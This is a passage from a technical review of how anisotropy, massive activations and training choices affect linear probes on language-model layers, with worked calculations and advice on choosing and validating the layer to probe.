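$$(\bar q + a_i)\cdot \bar k \;+\; \bar q \cdot b_j \;+\; a_i \cdot b_j.$$

The first term is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax, and the average key has no effect on attention. The average query does affect attention, because $\bar q \cdot b_j$ favours the same tokens for every query. A drift in the queries can therefore make many positions attend to the same few tokens.

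*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) provides further evidence that the attention pattern or the objective affects anisotropy. Feng, Ma and colleagues compared Llama models with versions that could attend in both directions and had been trained further to restore masked tokens. The average cosine similarity between random words was higher in every layer of the modified models. Because the attention pattern and the training changed together, we can't tell which was responsible.

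### Very long vectors on a few tokens

Many language models have tokens, called attention sinks, that receive attention from almost every position. The first token of the text is the most common sink. It often has a few extremely large coordinates, known as massive activations, and an early full stop or line break may have them too. Massive activations differ from rogue dimensions, which can be large for every token.

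*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how normalisation connects them to attention sinks. Suppose a vector with 4,096 coordinates has one coordinate of 1,000 and the rest are about 1. RMSNorm divides it by about 15.7, which leaves one coordinate of 64 and the rest near 0.06. The attention module then receives almost the same vector whichever token was there, so the token's key is nearly constant. A head can learn queries that match this key, which gives it somewhere to put its attention when no other token is useful. (Softmax weights have to add up to one.)

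However, attention sinks don't require massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that arranging the normalisation differently can suppress the activations while the sinks remain.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) connects massive activations to the compressed middle layers that Skean and colleagues described. In models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, attention sinks and compression appeared together when the first token's vector became extremely long in the middle layers. The paper proves that a massive activation necessarily compresses the representation, as measured by the entropy of the variance shares.

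For example, suppose a text has 100 token vectors, all perpendicular and of length 10. Each direction has 1% of the total squared length, and the entropy is $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits. If the first vector's length grows to 1,000, its direction has 99% of the total and the entropy falls to 0.14 bits, even though the other 99 vectors haven't changed. Low entropy in a middle layer may therefore be poor evidence about the vectors that a probe reads, unless the researcher leaves the first token out of the calculation.

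### Why the depth profiles disagree

Massive activations may also explain why the strongest direction's share of the variance peaks in the middle layers of next-token models, while the average cosine similarity Ethayarajh measured rose towards the final layer. Long vectors, such as those with massive activations, have more effect on the share of variance, whereas cosine similarity ignores length.

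Razzhigaev and colleagues computed the share on batches of at least 4,096 vectors. If the texts were 512 tokens long, a batch of 4,096 would contain eight first tokens. With the vector lengths from the last example, those eight would supply about 95% of the variance, even after centring, but would appear in only 0.4% of the pairs used to compute an average cosine. Centring also removes the shared component that makes GPT-2's last layer stand out in Ethayarajh's measure. Both profiles can therefore be correct for the same model.

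The flatter profiles of BERT-type models fit this explanation, because normalising after every block prevents one token's vector from becoming a hundred times longer than the others. Recomputing the profiles of next-token models without the first tokens would test the explanation directly.

### Token frequency in the final state

The output objective does affect the final state directly, because some tokens are more common than others. Section by section of the network, other mechanisms may also add to the anisotropy, but this one applies only where the model makes its prediction. Averaging the earlier equation for the centred log-probabilities, $r = \widetilde W s$, over many contexts gives

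$$\bar r = \widetilde W\, \bar s.$$

If all tokens had the same average log-probability, $\bar r$ would be zero. In real text, "the" is far more likely than "flooded" in most contexts, so neither $\bar r$ nor $\bar s$ is zero. The final states must therefore share a component that encodes how common each token is.

The objective doesn't determine how large this component is. Suppose the average log-probabilities of "the" and "flooded" differ by 8, and one coordinate of the state encodes the difference. If their unembedding rows differ by 1 in that coordinate, the state's average there must be 8, but if the rows differ by 8, an average of 1 is enough. When the rest of the state has a typical length of 4 and no shared direction, the average cosine between states is 0.8 in the first case and 0.06 in the second, although the predictions are identical. Weight decay, the optimiser and the final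 normalisation's learned scale can all influence which solution a model reaches. Consistent with this, Machina and Mercer find that the large Pythia models optimise their final normalisation for isotropy.

The location of the shared component also depends on the architecture. In a model with layer normalisation, the shift $\beta$ can supply it, so it may be absent from the raw state. RMSNorm normally has no such shift, so the raw states must already have a shared direction. BERT's prediction head has a separate learned offset for each token, which can encode frequency without using the state. This may be one reason why average cosine doesn't rise steeply in BERT's last layer as it does in GPT-2's. Gemma-2 has no such rise either, although it uses RMSNorm, so the shared direction required by the objective doesn't always make the last layer much more anisotropic than earlier ones.

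The output objective and anisotropy are therefore linked at the final layer, mainly through a component that all the states share. This component reflects general token frequencies, whereas specialisation is about which differences between texts the states retain.

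## Does anisotropy make a linear probe fail?

In principle, a linear probe can completely ignore both a component that all final states share, which raises their cosine similarities, and a coordinate with a very large scale. A probe can still fail on anisotropic vectors because of how the researcher trains it.

### What a linear probe can ignore

Take a layer's vectors $h$ and change them all in the same way, to $h' = Ah + c$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $c$ is a fixed vector. This is called an invertible affine change. It can shift the whole cloud of vectors, stretch it along some directions and rotate it. If a probe on the old vectors has weights $W$ and offsets $b$, give a probe on the new vectors the weights $W' = WA^{-1}$ and offsets $b' = b - WA^{-1}c$. Then

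$$W'h' + b' = WA^{-1}(Ah + c) + b - WA^{-1}c = Wh + b.$$

The two probes give every text the same logits, including texts outside the training set. The argument also works in reverse, because $A$ has an inverse. Both sets of vectors therefore allow the same linear classifiers and have the same lowest unpenalised loss.

A shared mean or stretched axes can't by themselves make a property unreadable to a linear probe. Suppose the average cosine similarity between a layer's vectors is 0.99, and subtracting the mean and rescaling the coordinates would bring it down to 0. If a linear probe can read sentiment from the corrected vectors, another can read it equally well from the originals.

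Standardisation is an invertible affine change as long as every coordinate varies. Whitening is also an invertible affine change, and it removes the correlations between coordinates as well, so that the variance is the same in every direction. Deleting the strongest principal components is not invertible, because the deleted directions can't be recovered. Dividing each vector by its own length is not an invertible affine change either.

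The proof requires the offset $b$. Without it, the probe's boundary must pass through the origin, so shifting the cloud can change how well the probe separates the classes. The proof also shows only that a good probe exists, and training may not find it.

### What the L2 penalty does to small features

The L2 penalty breaks the equivalence because it depends on the size of the weights, which $A^{-1}$ changes. The effect is easiest to calculate for ridge regression, which combines squared error with an L2 penalty. For one feature $x$ with mean zero, it minimises

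$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w x_i)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \lambda} = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n\sigma^2 + \lambda}\; \hat w_0,$$

where $\sigma$ is the feature's standard deviation and $\hat w_0$ is the weight without a penalty. With 1,000 examples, a penalty of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, $n\sigma^2$ is 0.1, so the feature keeps $0.1/1.1$, or about 9%, of its weight. After standardisation, $n\sigma^2$ is 1,000 and the feature keeps 99.9%.

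Logistic regression has no exact formula of this kind, but if we approximate its loss near $w = 0$ and use scikit-learn's default penalty, we get the same formula with $n\sigma^2/4$ in place of $n\sigma^2$. Under this approximation, the unstandardised feature keeps about 2.4% of its weight.

A probe can put less weight on a feature without becoming less accurate. If this is the only feature and the classes are balanced, the score keeps its sign and the probe only becomes less confident. Accuracy falls when the weight on a useful feature shrinks but the weights on useless features do not.

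For example, suppose the labels are 1 and −1, one coordinate equals 0.01 times the label, and another 100 coordinates contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 1,000 examples and a penalty of 1, ridge regression gives the useful coordinate about 8% of the weight it would have without the penalty, so it contributes ±0.08 to the score of a new text. The regression fits the rest of the labels using chance correlations in the noise, which add a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.31 to the score. As a result, the score has the right sign for only about 61% of new texts. After standardisation, the useful coordinate accounts for almost all the variation in the labels, the noise gets almost no weight, and accuracy is practically 100%.

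The penalty can also help the probe. If the property lies along a high-variance direction and the low-variance directions contain noise, the penalty suppresses the noise, and standardising would restore some of its influence. The effect depends on how the label lines up with the high-variance directions. Gonzalez-Gutierrez, Primadhanty and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Text Representations by Measuring Task Alignment*, asked whether good text classification depends on the geometry of the space or on its alignment with the task. They found that an alignment score based on hierarchical clustering could explain classification performance.

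Whitening is riskier than standardisation when examples are scarce. If there are no more examples than dimensions, whitening on the training set usually makes all the training vectors equally distant from each other, regardless of the texts' content. The probe then has no high-variance directions to rely on. Standardisation estimates only one mean and one standard deviation per coordinate, so a small sample does much less harm.

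### Few examples, slow training and rounding

Even without the penalty, a probe still depends on the scale of the coordinates if the training set is small. When one plane can separate the training classes, many others can too, and the training method determines which one the probe uses. For example, a training set might contain only a positive text at $(10, 1)$ and a negative one at $(-10, -1)$, where only the second coordinate carries sentiment and the first matches it by coincidence. Gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the plane with the widest margin, which relies mostly on the first coordinate and so misclassifies a new positive text at $(-10, 1)$. If the coordinates were standardised, they would count equally and the new text would fall exactly on the boundary.

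Gradient descent also learns slowly when directions have very different scales, because the direction with the largest scale limits the step size. A bigger step would make the weights diverge. The XLNet coordinate with a mean of 180 has a mean square of at least 32,400, compared with about 0.6 for an ordinary coordinate. With squared error and a step size of 1/32,400, each step removes less than 0.002% of the error in an ordinary coordinate's weight, so halving the error takes about 38,000 steps. A probe trained for one pass over a few thousand texts would take perhaps a hundred steps. Adam works better than plain gradient descent when a single coordinate is oversized, but not when the stretched direction runs across many coordinates.

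Rounding can destroy information. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the representable numbers between 128 and 256 are 1 apart. If a coordinate is 180.3 for positive reviews and 179.8 for negative ones, both round to 180, and standardising the coordinate afterwards cannot recover the difference. A separate coordinate with small values avoids this problem because representable numbers are closer together near zero.

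Pooling causes another problem when a few tokens have very long vectors. If the first token's vector has length 1,000, it adds a vector of length 10 to the average for a 100-token text but only 5 for a 200-token text. Pooled vectors may then differ mostly by text length. It helps to leave out the start marker, as Odonnat and colleagues did, but in models without one, an ordinary first word can have the long vector. Long vectors scattered through a text are harder to correct for, because they outweigh the other tokens in the average and no probe can undo the averaging. Normalising each token's vector before pooling, as at LN2, avoids this and may explain part of the gain there.

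*Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) describes a case where scale may have mattered. Wagh and Singh studied Mamba-130M, which summarises the text so far in a recurrent state. Across 1,000 pairs of sentences, the raw final states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. They trained a small neural network on these states to judge whether sentences are grammatical. With each of three random seeds, the network put all 1,043 validation sentences in the more common class.

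Wagh and Singh conclude that the network's input was effectively constant. But the states must differ in useful ways, because the same kind of state gave 79.0% accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews. Always guessing one class would get about half right. A cosine of 0.9999 means the part specific to each sentence is about 1% as long as the shared part. The network first normalised each vector across its own coordinates, which leaves the shared part in place. Standardising each coordinate across sentences would remove the shared part and enlarge the differences about a hundredfold. If the network still failed, the states would probably contain little usable information about grammaticality.

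### Do separate classes require anisotropy?

Mickus and colleagues make an argument in the opposite direction: a linear classifier benefits from anisotropic vectors, because strict isotropy conflicts with separated classes. They measure separation with the silhouette score. For each point, this compares the average distance to its own class, $a$, with the average distance to the nearest other class, $b$:

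$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

The score is highest when points in the same class are close together and different classes are far apart. The variance of a cloud of points is proportional to the sum of squared distances over all pairs. Mickus and colleagues take isotropy to mean making all these distances large, including those within a class. Under this definition, isotropy conflicts with a high score unless every point has its own label. Mickus and colleagues add that the ideal vectors for a linear classifier collapse each class to a point, so classification should also conflict with isotropy.

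The inference from distances to isotropy is not justified. IsoScore measures how evenly the variance is spread, so doubling every distance leaves it unchanged. In their limitations section, Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored the denominator that makes the score independent of scale. Three equally common classes collapsed onto the corners of an equilateral triangle are perfectly separated, yet their variance is equal in both dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, $d+1$ equally common classes can likewise be perfectly separated with equal variance in every dimension.

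The conflict arises when there are few classes, as in most probing tasks. If each of $K$ classes collapses to a point, the points span at most $K-1$ dimensions, so their IsoScore is at most $(K-2)/(d-1)$, which is zero for two classes.

But a linear probe doesn't need its classes to collapse. Whitening preserves every linear boundary, so if a set of vectors is linearly separable and can be whitened, whitening makes it isotropic and keeps it separable. For example, let the first coordinate be 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and fill the other 383 with unrelated noise of variance 1. The variance is the same in every direction, and a probe on the first coordinate makes no errors. The typical distance between two reviews is about 27.68 within a class and 27.75 between classes, so the silhouette score is only about 0.003 and clustering the reviews by distance would be hopeless.

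Mickus and colleagues trained a linear classifier together with the vectors it classified. They adjusted sentence embeddings for film-review sentiment and for logical relations between sentences, and word2vec embeddings for parts of speech and broad word meanings. Over 1,000 updates, the classes became better separated and IsoScore fell. The Pearson correlations between silhouette score and IsoScore were −0.81, −0.88, −0.95 and −0.98 on the four tasks. A replication with three sentence-embedding models on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard language-understanding benchmark, gave correlations of −0.84 or stronger.

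These correlations compare successive moments of the same training runs. Any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions during training will correlate strongly, so this is weaker evidence of a general law than it looks. Each text's vector could also move independently, unlike the vectors in a frozen layer. The sentiment task had about 4.1 million trainable parameters for 10,662 reviews. Mickus and colleagues held out no data, and they note that their argument concerns ideal optima and doesn't establish how trained models behave on new texts. They also allow that encouraging isotropy could be a reasonable way to keep vectors from becoming tied to one set of classes. Their result is good evidence that training on labels makes vectors anisotropic, but it doesn't show that making a frozen layer more isotropic would harm a probe.

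### Changing isotropy and measuring the effect

Results on clustering fit the distance argument. Mickus and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ait-Saada and Nadif, who found that text representations clustered well after being made highly anisotropic. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites the same study more cautiously, as evidence that more isotropy doesn't necessarily improve clustering. Clustering algorithms work with distances, though, so this evidence doesn't apply to a trained linear probe.

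*On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the 2022 calibration study, compared three methods of changing isotropy while training a model for a task. Cosine regularisation penalises similar rows in the output matrix, spectrum control evens out that matrix's singular values, and a flow model maps the hidden states to an isotropic space through an invertible nonlinear function. On GLUE, with BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, calibration led to a statistically significant improvement in only two cases.

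Some of the losses were large. With spectrum control, models judging whether sentences are grammatical always gave the same answer. In English–Romanian translation, it raised an isotropy measure from 0.88 to 1.00 but cut the BLEU score from 26.2 to 22.9. However, two of the three methods act on the output matrix instead of the hidden states. All the models also trained further, and the losses could come from disrupting that training.

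Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, added a version of IsoScore to the loss to raise or lower isotropy while fine-tuning BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks. Encouraging anisotropy beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, and the average gain across all 27 was about 0.35 points. Tuning the regularised models covered up to 24 extra combinations of settings, so selection may explain some of this small gain. Increasing isotropy tended to lower performance.

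They also tested a penalty on the average cosine similarity between the last layer's vectors. It moved the vectors' mean towards zero but left IsoScore at 0.007 or less after fine-tuning on a sentiment task. The penalty therefore removed a shift that a linear classifier could have corrected for with its bias term, but barely changed how the variance was spread across directions.

Zhou and colleagues (2020) ran the closest experiment to whitening before a probe. According to Rudman and Eickhoff, their method applies a modified form of whitening to BERT's last hidden state just before the classification head, and it improved results on several GLUE datasets only minimally. Full whitening wouldn't let a linear head draw any new boundaries, so any gain would have to come from easier training or a different effective penalty. Because the models were also fine-tuned, we can't tell from this experiment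 how much whitening would help a probe on frozen final states.

### Geometry and performance in 108 models

If anisotropy badly damaged representations, models with more anisotropic final states should perform worse. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this with the 108 small models whose effective rank they had measured, using final-layer states at the last token. The table gives Spearman correlations with loss, first as measured and then after controlling for all the training settings.

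| Outcome | Effective rank of final states | Average cosine of final states |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on text like the training data | 0.77 → −0.12 | 0.39 → −0.03 |
| Loss on programming code | 0.83 → 0.12 | 0.13 → −0.03 |
| Loss after fine-tuning on mathematical web pages | 0.91 → −0.31 | 0.65 → −0.33 |

*A positive correlation means that higher values went with higher loss.*

Before controls, models whose final states were spread more evenly did worse, but this mostly reflected differences in model size and amount of training data. After controlling for these differences, little of the relationship remained except on fine-tuning, where the two measures of anisotropy gave opposite results. Lower fine-tuning loss went with less anisotropy by effective rank but more by average cosine. For loss on familiar text, adding either measure to a prediction based on model size, compute and training data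 explained less than 1% more of the variation.

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that geometric measures mainly reflect training choices and can't replace testing a model on the task. Their study is evidence against using anisotropy as a general measure of quality. It is only indirect evidence about what a probe can read, because they trained no probes, and all their models were small.

### The unexplained failure in Pythia-70M

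In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) were unable to train a linear probe that beat chance on the final layer of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, "for unclear reasons". The probe was meant to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. They averaged the layer's vectors over each biography's tokens and trained a logistic regression for one pass over the data, using AdamW (a variant of Adam) with a learning rate of 0.01. The same method worked on the second-to-last layer.

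The same appendix also describes the final layer as only slightly worse, which is hard to reconcile with chance-level performance. The two statements may refer to different runs. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports similar trouble with the same model and task, and it also describes the final layer both as at chance and as only slightly worse. But it used the same training recipe, so a flaw in that recipe would have affected both studies.

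Missing information seems an unlikely cause. Like the topic of a football text, a nurse's profession should make related words more likely at many positions, so averaging over positions should preserve it. In one training set, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so "he" and "she" would have been enough to tell the two professions apart.

Poor conditioning could produce this failure. At the start of training, Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate, here 0.01, whatever the size of the gradient. Suppose the component shared by all biographies has an average absolute value of 5 across the 512 coordinates of Pythia-70M's vectors. If a batch contains slightly more nurses than professors, this component can determine the sign of nearly every weight's update. A single step then changes every biography's score by up to $0.01 \times 512 \times 5 = 25.6$. The probe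 would assign every biography to one class, and a later batch could push them all into the other.

This remains a hypothesis because the calculation uses an invented size for the shared component. Anisotropy alone can't explain the failure at the final layer, because the probe in the same study worked at the second-to-last layer, where vectors for single keywords such as "nurse" and "university" had very high cosines until Marks and colleagues subtracted their mean. For anisotropy to explain the failure, the final layer would need a larger shared component or a more uneven spread. Alternatively, the code might have had an error specific to that layer.

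A few inexpensive tests could separate these possibilities.

| Test on the final layer | Result if conditioning is the problem | Result if the information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Standardise the coordinates and repeat the original training | Accuracy on new biographies rises well above chance | Accuracy stays near chance |
| Keep the raw vectors but train until the loss stops falling, using a second-order solver in high precision | Accuracy on new biographies rises well above chance | The probe may fit the training labels but stays near chance on new ones |
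| Add a small artificial signal that matches the label, then repeat the original training | The probe misses the signal | The probe finds the signal |

It would also help to check training accuracy on a small sample. With 512 dimensions and only 400 biographies, a linear probe should be able to fit the labels, so if training accuracy stayed near 50% after prolonged training with the original optimiser, the optimiser or the code would be at fault. If the probe still failed on new biographies after standardisation and with a better solver, wider nonlinear probes and more data would show whether the profession was recoverable.

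### Trained probes and cosine readout

Anisotropy mainly makes a trained linear probe harder to fit. It can greatly reduce accuracy when the label lies along a low-variance direction and the researcher uses a strong penalty, few examples or a poor optimiser. Standardising the coordinates removes much of that risk. Odonnat and colleagues did this for their vision probes, and middle layers still beat the last one on the Quickdraw sketches. Uneven coordinate scales therefore can't explain every final-layer deficit, though standardisation doesn't remove correlations between coordinates.

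Shared components and large coordinates directly affect cosine similarity. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* cites several studies in which more isotropic embeddings performed better on sentence similarity and document retrieval. Some of those gains may come from removing the mean, which changes cosines without making the variance more even across directions.

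Even when vectors are compared by cosine, their average cosine is a poor guide to their quality. Wagh and Singh compared the cosines of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. RoBERTa's classification-token vectors had an average cosine of 0.9985, and their cosines had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the ratings. Mamba's averaged outputs had a slightly lower average cosine, 0.9966, but a rank correlation of only 0.24.

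## How should a layer be chosen and a low score interpreted?

After dealing with uneven coordinate scales, a researcher still has to decide which layer to probe. They can use labelled data to decide, as long as they choose the layer on one set of texts and report its score on another.

1. Split the labelled texts into training, validation and test sets, and keep related texts in the same set. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 language models for spelling properties such as a word's last letter. They never put the same word in both training and test data, so their probes couldn't succeed by memorising words.
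2. At every layer, standardise the vectors with the training set's means and standard deviations, then train probes with several penalty strengths. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tries five values, from 0.01 to 100.
3. Choose the layer and penalty with the best validation score.
4. Score the chosen probe once on the test set, next to a final-layer probe with its own best penalty.

The search takes little compute because one run of the model on each text produces the vectors for all layers. If labels are scarce, cross-validation within the training data can replace the validation set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose among 32 layers this way, using a probe that needs no iterative training.

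### What happens without held-out data

Picking the layer with the best test score inflates the gain even when all the layers are equally good. Suppose each of 32 layers has a true accuracy of 80%, and the highest-scoring layer gets 84% on a sample of 400 texts. A researcher who uses those texts as the test set reports a false gain of 4 points. Using them as a validation set avoids this error, because the chosen layer's expected score on new test texts is still 80%.

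The size of the inflation varies. In Acharya and colleagues' experiments, picking the best of 12 layers after seeing the scores added only 0.1 to 1.9 points per task. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, found a larger effect in models of brain recordings. The best layer on the test data scored an average of 0.034 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the layer chosen on validation data. In 9 of 36 cases, the layer chosen on validation data did worse than the output layer, even though the best layer on the test data did better than the output layer.

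A small validation set can also lead to a poor choice of layer, so inflation does not explain all of that difference. In one case, the chosen layer scored 0.139 below the output layer. The validation and test sets had fewer than 160 short recordings each, and the test recordings came from only four people. A sensible precaution is to keep a default layer unless another beats it on validation data by more than the score varies between random splits.

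The validation texts also have to resemble the intended use. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) used validation to choose layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two lie-detection probes, and both were weak or near chance on most evaluations. Moving to layer 22 didn't fully solve the problem. One probe's scores at that layer ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across evaluations, so it ranked the answers the wrong way round on some of them.

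### Fixed depths and mixtures of layers

Probing at a fixed depth requires no labels to choose the layer, but that depth can be wrong for a particular model or task. Odonnat and colleagues found that probing LN2 at 60% depth beat the final layer in 77.8% of 216 combinations of language model and task. The rule doesn't apply to their vision models, for which they chose the activation inside the last block's feedforward network. That choice improved results in 63.7% of 270 cases.

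The developers of ELMo introduced a way to avoid choosing a single layer. Their scalar mix learns one weight per layer and adds up the vectors:

$$h_{\text{mix}} = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{L} s_j h_j, \qquad s_j = \frac{e^{w_j}}{\sum_k e^{w_k}}.$$

The researcher trains the weights $w_j$ and the overall scale $\gamma$ together with the probe. This adds very few parameters, but it requires the vectors from every layer, and the longest vectors can dominate the sum unless the researcher normalises each layer first. A linear probe on the mix computes $\gamma \sum_j s_j W h_j$ plus an offset, so it applies the same $W$ to every layer and can't adapt if sentiment lies along different directions in different layers.

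A probe trained on all the layers concatenated has separate weights for each layer, but for a 32-layer model with 4,096 dimensions per layer, that means about 131,000 weights per class. With only a few hundred training examples, such a probe can easily overfit.

Attention can instead weight the layers differently for each input. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) took the classification token and the average of the image patches from every layer of nine vision transformers, and trained a small attention module to combine them. Across 20 datasets, this module beat a linear probe on the last layer's classification token by an average of 5.54 points. The table compares it with their other probes.

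| Probe | Average gain (points) | Datasets with a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, both summary vectors, linear | 1.31 | 3 |
| Last layer, both summary vectors, attention | 1.84 | 0 |
| Last layer, all tokens, attention | 5.31 | 3 |
| All layers, both summary vectors, concatenated, linear | 3.80 | 4 |
| All layers, both summary vectors, attention | 5.54 | 0 |

*Averages over the 20 datasets, calculated from the results for each dataset.*

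With the same summary vectors and attention, adding the earlier layers raised the score by 3.7 points. But attention over all the last layer's tokens gained almost as much without any earlier layers, so much of what the ordinary probe had missed was still in the last layer, spread over the image patches. The gains also varied by dataset. House numbers and traffic signs accounted for more than a third of the total, while the gain on CIFAR-10 was under one point.

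The attention module is large for a probe, with about 3–6% as many parameters as the model. On two datasets it overfitted and did slightly worse than concatenation. It is also nonlinear, so its success doesn't show that any single layer represents the property linearly. It is better suited to building a classifier than to finding where a model represents a property.

Averaging all the layers with equal weights can also help predict which language model will do best after fine-tuning, without fine-tuning every candidate. *Choose Your Transformer* (Garbas, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) tested this with 20 models using LogME, which scores how well a linear model can fit the labels from frozen vectors, averaged over the linear model's possible weights to limit overfitting. Across six tasks, the score's average correlation with the fine-tuned results was 0.58 using the last layer, 0.86 using the average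 of all layers and 0.85 using each model's best layer.

Averaging vectors across layers matched a layer search at ranking models and needed only one estimate per model. With a closely related score, the estimate for BERT on one sentiment dataset took 28 seconds, compared with 40 for the layer search and 498 for fine-tuning. However, the average doesn't show which layer was useful, and even if it ranks models well, the averaged vectors may not be the best input for a probe.

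### A two-by-two test for a low score

When the final layer scores poorly, training linear and nonlinear probes on both its raw and its standardised vectors can narrow down the cause. The researcher should tune the penalty separately for each of these four probes and run the same four on a middle layer. In the table, "high" means close to the middle layer's best score.

| Linear, raw | Linear, standardised | Nonlinear, raw | Nonlinear, standardised | Likely explanation |
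|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Either | High | The property is linearly readable, but uneven scales made the probe hard to train |
| Low | Low | High | High | The property is present in a less linear form, or the nonlinear probe learned the task itself |
| Low | Low | Low | High | The form is less linear and uneven scales also interfere with training |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | These probes can't recover the property from this layer with this much data |

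Any difference in score between raw and standardised vectors comes from how the probe is trained. Control tasks can help separate the two explanations in the second row. If all four scores are low, the next step is to add labelled examples and try a wider network. If the middle layer also fails, the cause may be noisy labels or the wrong token, and there is no specific evidence against the final layer.

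If the nonlinear probe scores well below the linear one, as Li and Subramani's often did at the final layer, adding a direct linear connection from the nonlinear probe's input to its output helps, because the nonlinear probe can then represent any linear probe.

None of the studies discussed here trained all four probes. Jeon and colleagues came closest, training linear and nonlinear probes on the output layer. Adding a hidden layer to the probe improved the score by more than three points in at most one of 18 cases, so information being encoded nonlinearly couldn't explain most of the losses they had found at the output layer.

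### Checking the measurement

Several other choices can produce a low score at any layer. To rule out the normalisation point as the cause, the researcher should extract $h_L$ directly from the last block and compare it with the vector after the final normalisation. A comparison across layers should use either unnormalised or normalised vectors throughout.

The token position can matter more than the layer. Acharya and colleagues found that a probe could barely read a word's length from the word's own tokens in a sentence with no question, beating a baseline based on the word's letters by only 0.3 points. When the prompt asked for the length and included three worked examples, the probe beat the baseline by 38.3 points at the prompt's last token. Someone who had probed only the word's tokens might have concluded that the models don't represent length.

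For whole texts, the last token and an average over tokens are both worth comparing. Learned pooling is another option, but it isn't always better. When Jeon and colleagues replaced averaging with attention, the output layer's score fell in all six cases.

If the best regularisation penalty is the largest or smallest one tried, the range was too narrow. Using the same penalty for every layer can also favour some layers over others, especially if the vectors aren't standardised.

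### Baselines

A probe on the input embeddings shows how well the label can be predicted from the words alone. If averaged input embeddings already predict a review's sentiment with 85% accuracy, a final-layer score of 86% is little evidence that the layer represents anything about context. The baseline should average the embeddings over the whole text, even if the main probe uses only the last token, because the last token's input embedding contains nothing about the words before it.

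Acharya and colleagues used probes to measure how much spelling information a word's tokens carry beyond what simple word features could predict. In the models they tested, about 70% of that information was already in the input embeddings. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found a related pattern with biased language in GPT-2 Small and BERT. On its harder datasets, the last layer was never the best, and layer 1 or 2 was the best in five of eight comparisons. The paper attributes this to particular words signaling the bias, because early layers preserve word information best. A peak in an early layer may therefore mean only that the label depends on vocabulary.

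Simpler baselines can expose flaws in the dataset. When Acharya and colleagues asked how often a letter occurs in a word, always guessing the most common answer was right 31.1% of the time, but predicting from word length alone was right 43.9% of the time. Probes on only 2 of the 16 models beat the best word-based baseline. After a redesign removed the main shortcuts, probes on 14 models did.

Probing an untrained copy of the model tests whether the training objective causes a late decline in scores. The largest gap that Jeon and colleagues confirmed with held-out selection was 0.202, between an early layer and the output of a model they had built. A randomly initialised copy had a similar curve across layers, so they attributed the gap to the architecture. Without that control, the gap would have looked like evidence that the later layers had specialised for the training objective.

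### When the final layer is the right choice

The final layer is the natural place to study what a model is about to output. To find out which of several answers the model favours, a researcher can compare their logits without a probe. A probe might mislead, because it can use differences that don't affect the answer. Acharya and colleagues found that typically only about 7% of the squared differences between the classes' average final states lay in the directions that determine the possible answers' relative logits.

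The last layer is also a sensible default if the model's training matches the intended use, as when it was fine-tuned on the probe's task or trained to produce text embeddings. A prompt that makes the probed property the next thing to predict can have a similar effect. Even then, it is worth quickly comparing other layers, since an earlier layer of LLM2Vec beat the last one even though the model was trained for embeddings.

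### A high score doesn't show that the model uses the information

In the smallest models that Acharya and colleagues tested, the probe was about 42 points more accurate than the model's own answers at identifying a word's last letter. This gap shows that information a probe can read doesn't always reach the output. It doesn't measure the model's unused ability, because the probe had hundreds of labelled examples and the model had three.

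Testing whether the model uses the information a probe finds requires changing the vector and observing the output. At a middle layer, this means running all the later blocks again. At the final layer, a change of $\delta$ in the normalised state changes the logits by exactly $W_U\delta$, so a single matrix multiplication shows which tokens become more or less likely.
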